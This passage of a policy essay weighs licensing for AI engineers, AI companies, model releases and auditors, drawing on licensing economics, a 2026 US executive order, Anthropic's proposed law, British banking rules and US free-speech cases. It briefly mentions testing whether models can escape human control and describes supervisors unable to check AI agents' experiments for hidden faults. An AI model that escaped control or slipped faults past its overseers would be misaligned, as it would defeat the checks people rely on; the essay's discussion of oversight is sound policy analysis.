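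The effect on self-taught researchers depends on the entry rules. Requiring an accredited degree would have kept Chris Olah out of commercial work, while a practical exam open to anyone would have let him in, as long as the fee was low and he had access to the necessary computers. Sharma leaves this choice to the board, most of whose members would probably have degrees.

### Would the work move abroad?

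If only one country required a licence, companies might move the work elsewhere. This would be fairly easy, because several American AI companies already have research offices in London and Zurich, and an engineer there can use a data centre in Texas.

A government can apply a licensing requirement to AI products made abroad by attaching it to the sale. A licensed engineer would then have to approve any model offered to American customers, wherever the company trained it. Drug companies likewise can't avoid American safety rules by moving a factory to Ireland. A large company would be unlikely to give up the American market to avoid having a few dozen of its staff examined.

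This answer doesn't work for research or for models that a company keeps to itself, because there is no sale to control. Sharma's licence is also weakest in those cases. A government could put conditions on the use of large data centres inside its borders, but a company could rent one in another country.

Researchers sometimes move to escape restrictions. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco for Cambridge while American politicians were arguing over whether to fund research on human embryos. Yet Britain licensed this research and required official approval for each project. Pedersen's move suggests that some researchers will accept a licensing system if it comes with clear permission and money. An AI researcher might make the same choice if her country's rules were unpredictable, as they were for Anthropic's foreign staff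 in June 2026.

### Do licences improve the work?

Sharma argues that critics have not produced enough evidence to justify abolishing licences. Economists have measured the effects in several occupations, and some of their results support her.

The strongest support for licensing comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson and three other economists studied laws that required American midwives to have a licence. States and cities passed these laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the economists could compare changes in maternal deaths between places with a law in force and places without one. They estimated that requiring a licence reduced maternal mortality by 6 to 7 per cent. Early in the century, six to nine women died per 1,000 births. At a rate of seven, a 6.5 per cent reduction would save one woman for about every 2,200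 births.

Infection caused many of these deaths, and midwives could prevent some of them by washing their hands and sterilising their instruments. The study therefore gives some support to licences that make AI engineers follow precautions experts already understand. It is much weaker evidence that a licence would protect against dangers experts don't know how to prevent, or against engineers who mean harm.

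Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages by about 15 per cent and cut employment by about 29 per cent. Customers valued the licensed work more, which offset about 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Workers and customers together lost about 12 per cent of the benefit they had got from the occupation.

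These figures don't include occupations such as medicine that every state licenses, where the case for a licence is usually strongest. The method also estimates quality from what customers are willing to pay. A company that buys an AI model won't pay much extra to protect strangers from a cyberattack, so the method would miss most of the benefit that supporters of an AI licence hope for. The loss of workers may still be relevant, because even if a licence kept only a tenth as large a share of people out of AI, some of them would be people who look for dangerous faults.

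In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and two colleagues used data from an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The site showed a worker's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could compare how customers responded to the same worker before and after the licence appeared. Customers cared more about reviews and prices than about the licence. Where state rules were stricter, prices were higher and there was less competition, but ratings were no better and customers were no more likely to return to the site.

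Customers can see whether a painter has done a neat job, but bad wiring may work perfectly until it starts a fire. Their ratings are therefore a fair measure of painting but a poor measure of electrical safety. Customers might similarly give high ratings to an AI model with a dangerous ability that they never use.

Even a good study could not measure how a licence affects catastrophes. Anderson and his colleagues could detect a change of 6 or 7 per cent because thousands of American women died in childbirth every year. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster was 1 per cent a year and a licence reduced it by 7 per cent, to 0.93 per cent. Over 50 years the expected number of disasters would fall from 0.5 to 0.465, a difference too small to see in the record. The licence might still be worth having, since at a cost of $1 trillion per disaster it would save an average of $700 million a year. But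 a useless licence would probably leave an equally clean record, and its holders could defend it for decades. A board would have to look at more common failures, such as how often licence holders miss a fault that examiners have planted in a model, and hope that people who find planted faults also prevent disasters.

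## Licensing AI companies instead of people

Most proposals to license frontier AI would require permission for a company, a model or a training run, rather than for individual engineers. Building a frontier model takes a very large data centre, many people, and executives who agree to pay for it and later decide to release it. An authority that can stop the company at one of those points doesn't have to decide who counts as an AI engineer, which Sharma's proposal leaves to a board.

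### The first proposals

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would hold licensees to safety standards and could revoke their licences.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the fullest early argument that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons for acting before a model reaches the public: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent people from misusing a released model, and copies can spread quickly. They called for safety standards, a duty to register and report large projects, and some way to enforce the standards. The options for enforcement included a regulator with power to punish companies and a licence requirement for deploying, and potentially for developing, a frontier model.

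The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would have needed such licences themselves. Friedman would have been suspicious of this, because he expected the pressure to license a trade to come from people in that trade.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested identifying the models that needed regulating by first looking at the computing power used in training, which officials can estimate before training begins. The usual estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information, covers models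 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over twice as many. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger because better data or a new training method can make a smaller model just as capable. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI was not yet precise enough for a law.

A licence could apply at several stages. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave an example in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith thought that a licence for release alone would come too late, because a rival government could steal a model from a badly protected data centre during training. Licensing the training run would also cover models that a company never sells, which Sharma's licence may not. But the officials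 in charge would need to understand the technology, and Smith noted that most people with that knowledge worked in companies and universities.

### Wheeler's objection

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio-frequency licences. His experience there turned him against Altman's idea. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that broadcasters had gradually weakened the public duties attached to their licences while keeping the protection from competitors. He expected AI licences to enrich large companies in the same way.

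He also thought licensing was impractical. The commission has to hunt for pirate radio stations, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up with free open models. According to a leaked Google email he quoted, one person could now experiment using "a beefy laptop".

A laptop is enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a frontier one, so a licence could still control the expensive training stage. It would also have to cover publication of the weights, because a regulator cannot control a model once people have downloaded it. It would do little about open models from countries without a similar rule.

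A high threshold could protect small companies, since they would need no licence until they trained a very large model. But a start-up would face the licensing process just as it became a serious competitor to the companies that already had licences. Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" and wanted a new agency to set standards for everyone who offers AI, not only for a few licence holders.

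### Voluntary tests and unpublished criteria

The US government tried a voluntary version in 2026. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House invited AI executives in late May to watch President Trump sign an order on frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others objected overnight. Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June.

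Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using the test.
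3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of access and that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

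Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, argued later in June that the order had created a licensing system anyway. His examples in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a note that its views are not OpenAI's, were that the government had cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in the dispute over foreign nationals, and that OpenAI was reportedly limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a standard, and feared that the standard would be secret or soon out of date. Delay is expensive because a developer earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale.

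Ball was too pessimistic about how long the restrictions would last. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's main model. His examples also differ legally. The Fable letter imposed a real licence requirement, though under export law rather than the June order. OpenAI received a request, which it could in theory have refused. But Ball was right that criteria were missing, and the department gave none in its vague explanation for lifting the controls. With a published licensing rule, even a strict one, companies would at least have known which tests to run.

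### Amodei's outline

Anthropic wanted the government to go further. Eight days after Trump signed the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out "an early outline" of a law with five elements:

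1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out compulsory tests.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones.
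5. The government could block a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities had passed set limits if its safeguards had not kept up.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the outline, adds that states could pass stricter rules and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the law. This liability would avoid the problem with Sharma's professional standard, which could protect an engineer who followed a careless industry's customs.

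The power to block training or deployment in Amodei's outline works much like a company licence, because a company that exceeds the limits can continue only if the government is satisfied with its safeguards. The outline doesn't require engineers to hold any qualification.

Anthropic had taken some of these steps voluntarily. It was working with embedded evaluators, had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and planned to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum Amodei wants in law. If only one company waited 60 days, it would lose ground to competitors. That is a reason for a law, but it also shows how much commercial pressure can weaken a voluntary promise.

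David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, attacked an earlier version of the plan, which relied on voluntary evaluators. He argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly addresses this objection by adding a power to block, but it still needs Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and their leaders want an AI law, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

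Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the outline but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. Common Dreams quotes his complaint that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. As a test, Bullock suggested that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

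It is also unclear how officials would decide when to block a model. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, pointed out in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that, by Amodei's own account, the measures of ability on which blocking depends are still being developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in a plan that OpenAI published in June, which described in detail how federal law should override state law but gave much less detail on measurement, thresholds or who would do the assessing.

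Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further, arguing that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies could continue to take the same risks "with a stamp of approval". They are probably right if officials approve models when the tests are inconclusive. If officials refuse, the law could work almost as a ban, which is roughly what Ball feared in June. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

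### When AI does the research

AI models now do part of the work that an engineer's licence would cover. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic was assessing its own product and used its own models to make the ratings. But if the share is even roughly right, licences for individuals would already fail to cover some of the research.

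It is unclear who would hold the licence for that work. Licensing Claude itself would make little sense because a model has no career to lose, and the risk of losing a career is part of why a surgeon is careful. If an authority revoked Claude's licence, it would only be withdrawing the model from use, which a model licence already allows.

The engineer who supervises the model is a more plausible licence holder, but she may be unable to check everything she answers for. Suppose AI agents finish 200 experiments a day for her team, and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. If one of the 200 contains a serious hidden fault and she checks ten at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A licensing exam that tested her own research skills would do little to improve that chance, and a board that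 punished her for missing the fault would be punishing her for having too small a team.

The company is the more sensible licence holder because it decides how many agents to run and how many people to hire to check them. A rule for companies can also directly restrict AI systems that do research, which an engineer's licence can't. Amodei's waiting period would in effect do this by controlling when a new model may start working on its successors. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is too short, and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

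Automation weakens the case for licensing every engineer, but people still approve training runs and releases. As fewer people are involved in each decision, who they are matters more.

### Why a company licence may need names

A fine on a company comes out of its shareholders' money, and the manager who ignored a warning may keep his job and bonus. A company licence also doesn't cover people after they leave, and AI researchers change jobs often. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had left Anthropic by February 2025. Nobody accused him of wrongdoing, but a manager who had hidden a bad test result could move just as quickly, and the next employer might never hear about it.

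Britain faced a similar problem after the 2008 banking crisis. By 2013 its financial regulator had fined only one senior manager over the failure of HBOS, a large bank that needed a rescue. In 2016 the country introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, first for banks and later for most financial companies. It combines official approval of a few people with checks that the company makes on many more:

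1. A company that wants to appoint someone to a listed senior post, such as chief executive or head of risk, must first get a regulator's approval.
2. The application states what that person will be responsible for, so that nobody can later claim it was someone else's job.
3. The company itself certifies other staff who could do significant harm, such as certain traders and financial advisers. At least once a year it must confirm that each is honest, competent and financially sound.
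4. Before hiring someone for these posts, it must ask for references from employers over the past six years, and those references must disclose relevant misconduct.
5. If the company breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area, but it has to show that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this works for a technical decision. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in April 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. A regulator found he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready, and fined him £81,620. It punished him because it was his job to make sure the system was tested, even though he had not written it and could not have tested all of it himself.

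An AI law could similarly require official approval for the few people who decide when to start large training runs, how to protect the weights and whether to release models. The company would certify staff who can copy the weights or switch off safeguards. This would resemble the engineer's seal, but executives would have a duty as well as engineers. When people changed companies, their references would go to the new employer.

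The British system has limits. Abarca was fined five years after the failure, by which time an AI company would have replaced its models several times. A company may also be reluctant to refuse certification to a valuable employee. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of statute so that regulators could make them less burdensome. The regime also depends on the fact that British banks already need a licence to operate. American AI companies don't, so a regulator that disapproved of an AI executive would have no licence to withhold from her employer.

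### California's register of AI auditors

California is taking another approach in 2026, with a register for people who audit AI systems rather than those who build them. For example, under AB 1405, a state bill from 2025, auditors would enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires. The agency would publish their details, and the public could report misconduct. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since it doesn't test auditors' competence.

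Demand for auditors is likely to grow. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and Amodei's embedded evaluators could come from government-licensed private bodies. California and dozens of other governments want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning what the job involves, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

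Auditors are easier to license than researchers for the same reasons that penetration testers are, and there are far fewer auditors than AI engineers. A researcher who only studies a model would not have to register.

The main danger is that an auditor who depends on an AI company for fees, or hopes to work there, may be reluctant to report bad news. Accounting had this problem before the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. In 2002 Congress responded by creating a board that registers, inspects and can discipline the firms that audit public companies. Registering AI auditors without inspecting them would offer much less protection. Auditors also depend on what the company's staff show them, and an engineer who hid a failed test from them could still take a job at another AI company without appearing on any register.

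## When US free-speech law limits a licence for research

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech or of the press. California's register of AI auditors raises few free-speech problems because auditors sell a service to a client, but licensing researchers raises more because much of their work is writing and publishing. The amendment binds governments, not private companies, so a security researcher couldn't use it to challenge OpenAI for refusing her verified access. She could use it to challenge an Act of Congress that required her to get a licence before publishing a flaw.

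### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication until an official permits it, or a court order that forbids publication outright. American judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. An official who can refuse a licence can suppress a work before the public learns what it contains, and writers who will need that official's approval again may censor themselves.

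*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state that made cinemas submit their films to a board of censors. The Supreme Court required three safeguards for such a scheme:

1. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time.
2. A court has to be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor has to go to court to suppress the work, and has to prove its case there.

The NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s needed none of these, because authors could ignore the agency's advice. Breaking the export rules, however, was a crime, and two academics challenged those rules in court.

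### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption software but not hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build a cipher out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the program filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

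Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work. It told him he needed one for the program, for a set of instructions in English, and for the academic paper that explained the idea. He sued, and in June 1995 the department conceded that the paper was exempt. A trial judge ruled in his favour, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

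On 6 May 1999 two of the three appeal judges agreed. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as economists use graphs, so the export rules required a licence to publish. Officials judged whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which could justify almost any answer. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Appeals within the department had no firm deadline either, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

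The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The majority replied that officials should not gain the power to license speech just because computers would soon obey spoken commands. That reply is more persuasive today than in 1999 because people now direct AI models in plain English.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought exporting encryption code was more like shipping a machine than making a speech. Most people, in his view, wanted the code to keep their messages secret, and few could read it. He also noted that the rules let anyone publish the same code on paper. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open whether the government could require a licence with clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court.

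On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the judge dismissed his case and told him to return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce them against him. The 1999 opinion has not bound any court since its withdrawal, although people often cite it as having established that code is speech.

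### What Junger settled

Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were on its control list. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it included controlled software.

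A trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that what encryption code does outweighs what it expresses. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code and that courts should consider the code's function only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that its rule would directly reduce that harm. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the evidence didn't settle whether it did in this case. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new export rules.

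*Junger* is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it decided only that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither *Junger* nor *Bernstein* produced a lasting ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. They also left unsettled whether judges should treat such a licence as a prior restraint, as the *Bernstein* majority did, or apply the less strict test in *Junger*.

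That choice could decide a case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges applied a test like the one in *Junger* and found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

### Licences for people who work by talking

Lawyers do most of their work by speaking and writing, yet every state requires them to have a licence. Courts have treated such licences separately from prior restraints on publishing, though the two overlap when a licensed occupation includes writing for the public.

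Licensing and free speech came into conflict in *Lowe v. SEC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. Christopher Lowe kept publishing newsletters about shares after the Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked his registration as an investment adviser. Most of the justices avoided the constitutional question by finding that the law on advisers didn't cover his newsletters. Justice Byron White, joined by two others, thought the law did cover them and that applying it to Lowe violated the First Amendment.

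White distinguished a profession from ordinary speech by asking whether the speaker had a personal connection with a client. Someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that client is practising a profession, and the state can require a licence, whereas offering the same opinions to the public at large is ordinary speech. White added that even a proper professional licence could be unconstitutional if the authorities refused it because of an applicant's beliefs. His opinion isn't binding, and his remarks on personal advice weren't needed to decide the case, because nobody claimed that Lowe had given his readers any.

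Some lower courts later gave "professional speech" less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to display a notice about state services that included abortion. The Court recognised two situations in which states have more freedom: they can require professionals to disclose plain facts when advertising their services, and they can regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. For instance, a surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault.

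In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court applied this to a licensed counsellor. Colorado forbade counsellors to try to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of a patient under 18. Kaley Chiles, who used only conversation, argued that the ban controlled what she could say. On 31 March the Court agreed, 8–1. The law favoured one opinion over another because it allowed her to support a young client's identity but not to help a client who wanted to change it. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court had strongly hinted the ban would fail.

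The Court left Colorado's licence for counsellors in place. It said that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a job, and that a state's interest in qualifications doesn't automatically let it dictate a professional's point of view. It also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove an injury. Sharma's proposal for AI engineers would use both a disciplinary board and malpractice suits. After *Chiles*, the suits may be easier than board discipline to defend against a free-speech challenge when the alleged wrong is only advice.

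Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision might make speech-only treatments "effectively unregulatable", as quoted by CAFE. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote that a law restricting speech on a subject without taking sides would raise a harder question. A ban on explaining how to remove a model's safeguards would probably be such a law, so *Chiles* doesn't decide whether it would be constitutional.

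### Four possible AI rules

The constitutional question depends on the stage at which a licence applies. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of the four rules below, so the arguments about them rest on analogy.

**A licence to run a large training job** is probably the easiest to defend. A rule that covers every run above 10²⁶ operations applies regardless of what the model will later output, and the government could compare it to a building permit. The Bernstein majority accepted that a city may require such permits even though an official could misuse one against a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant. The strongest objection is that a language model exists to produce text. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers because it singled out the press. A rule on training runs could look similar if it covered only language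 models.

The building-permit comparison seems better as long as the conditions concern security and dangerous abilities. It would be much weaker if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's politics. Requiring "alignment" with American interests, Lutnick's phrase about Anthropic's model, would encourage such refusals.

**A licence to work at an AI company** would resemble other occupational licences. Since *Dent v. West Virginia*, courts have accepted entry conditions rationally connected to a person's fitness for the work. A test of whether an engineer can secure a model's weights or find a planted fault should meet that standard. Opponents could answer that Justice White's reasoning in *Lowe v. SEC* depended on a client who relies on the professional's judgement, and a frontier engineer usually has no such client. Much of the engineer's output is also code or technical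 writing, which can count as speech.

This objection is strongest against a licence that also restricts what people without one can say. The Institute for Justice (2018), a group that litigates against licensing rules, represented Mats Järlström, who had a Swedish engineering degree but no Oregon licence. Oregon's licensing board had fined him after he publicly criticised the formula for timing yellow traffic lights. A federal judge later ruled that the board had violated his rights. An AI licence could avoid this problem by covering only paid work on particular systems. The AI licensing board would also have to ignore applicants' opinions. Rejecting an engineer for signing or publicly criticising a letter in favour of banning advanced AI would be legally risky.

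**A licence to publish a method** would be the most likely to fail. It would apply to papers in ordinary English as well as to code, and publishing without permission would be illegal. The government's best precedent may be a 1979 case in which a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The National Research Council notes that the article used publicly available sources, and that the court lifted its order after a newspaper published similar information. In 2010 the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, although it recognised that the ban restricted speech.

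These cases suggest that a court might block a single paper containing, say, a tested recipe for a more dangerous virus. They give little support to requiring a licence for every paper on training AI models, since nearly all of those papers would be harmless. *The Progressive* case involved a single article, and no appeals court ruled on it. The government has more freedom to restrict what people publish if they have accepted access to its secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, so officials could more easily ask for the same promise from researchers who want access to classified tests of AI models.

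**A licence to release model weights** is the hardest case to predict. Supporters of open models can argue that researchers share results by publishing weights, which others then study, as Truthful AI did with Alibaba's model, so a licence would restrict scientific communication as it did for Bernstein. But the Bernstein majority relied on programmers writing source code for other people to read. Nobody can read several hundred billion numbers that way, and most people who download weights want to run the model. Judge Nelson's argument therefore fits weights better than it fitted Snuffle.

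Legal scholars have taken positions on whether the First Amendment protects the distribution of model weights and the output of AI models, but their views are not law. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota argued in 2024 that Americans have no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Peter Salib of the University of Houston has argued that even the text a model produces is not protected speech. Others consider AI output protected, partly because people have a right to receive information.

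If a court protected weights but applied the test in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the danger was real and that its licence would reduce it. Evidence that a model could help someone attack a power grid would help show the danger. It would be harder to show that the licence would reduce that danger if a Chinese company had already published a model that was nearly as capable. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic might have brought some of these questions to court if the controls had lasted longer.

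### Freedom of research in Europe

US free-speech law mainly protects communication, and the Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment protects a right to do experiments. European law more often protects research itself. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint", and Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research. A licence requirement for training AI models could therefore raise a direct question of scientific freedom in Germany even if it raised only a weak free-speech claim in the United States.

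European courts generally allow limits on these freedoms if the limits have a basis in law and are proportionate to a legitimate aim such as public safety. This is how Germany can require permits for work with dangerous pathogens. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care but does not presume that they are unlawful. Compared with an American government, a European one might therefore find it easier to defend a narrow licence for publishing dangerous methods, but need better reasons for licensing the research that produces them.
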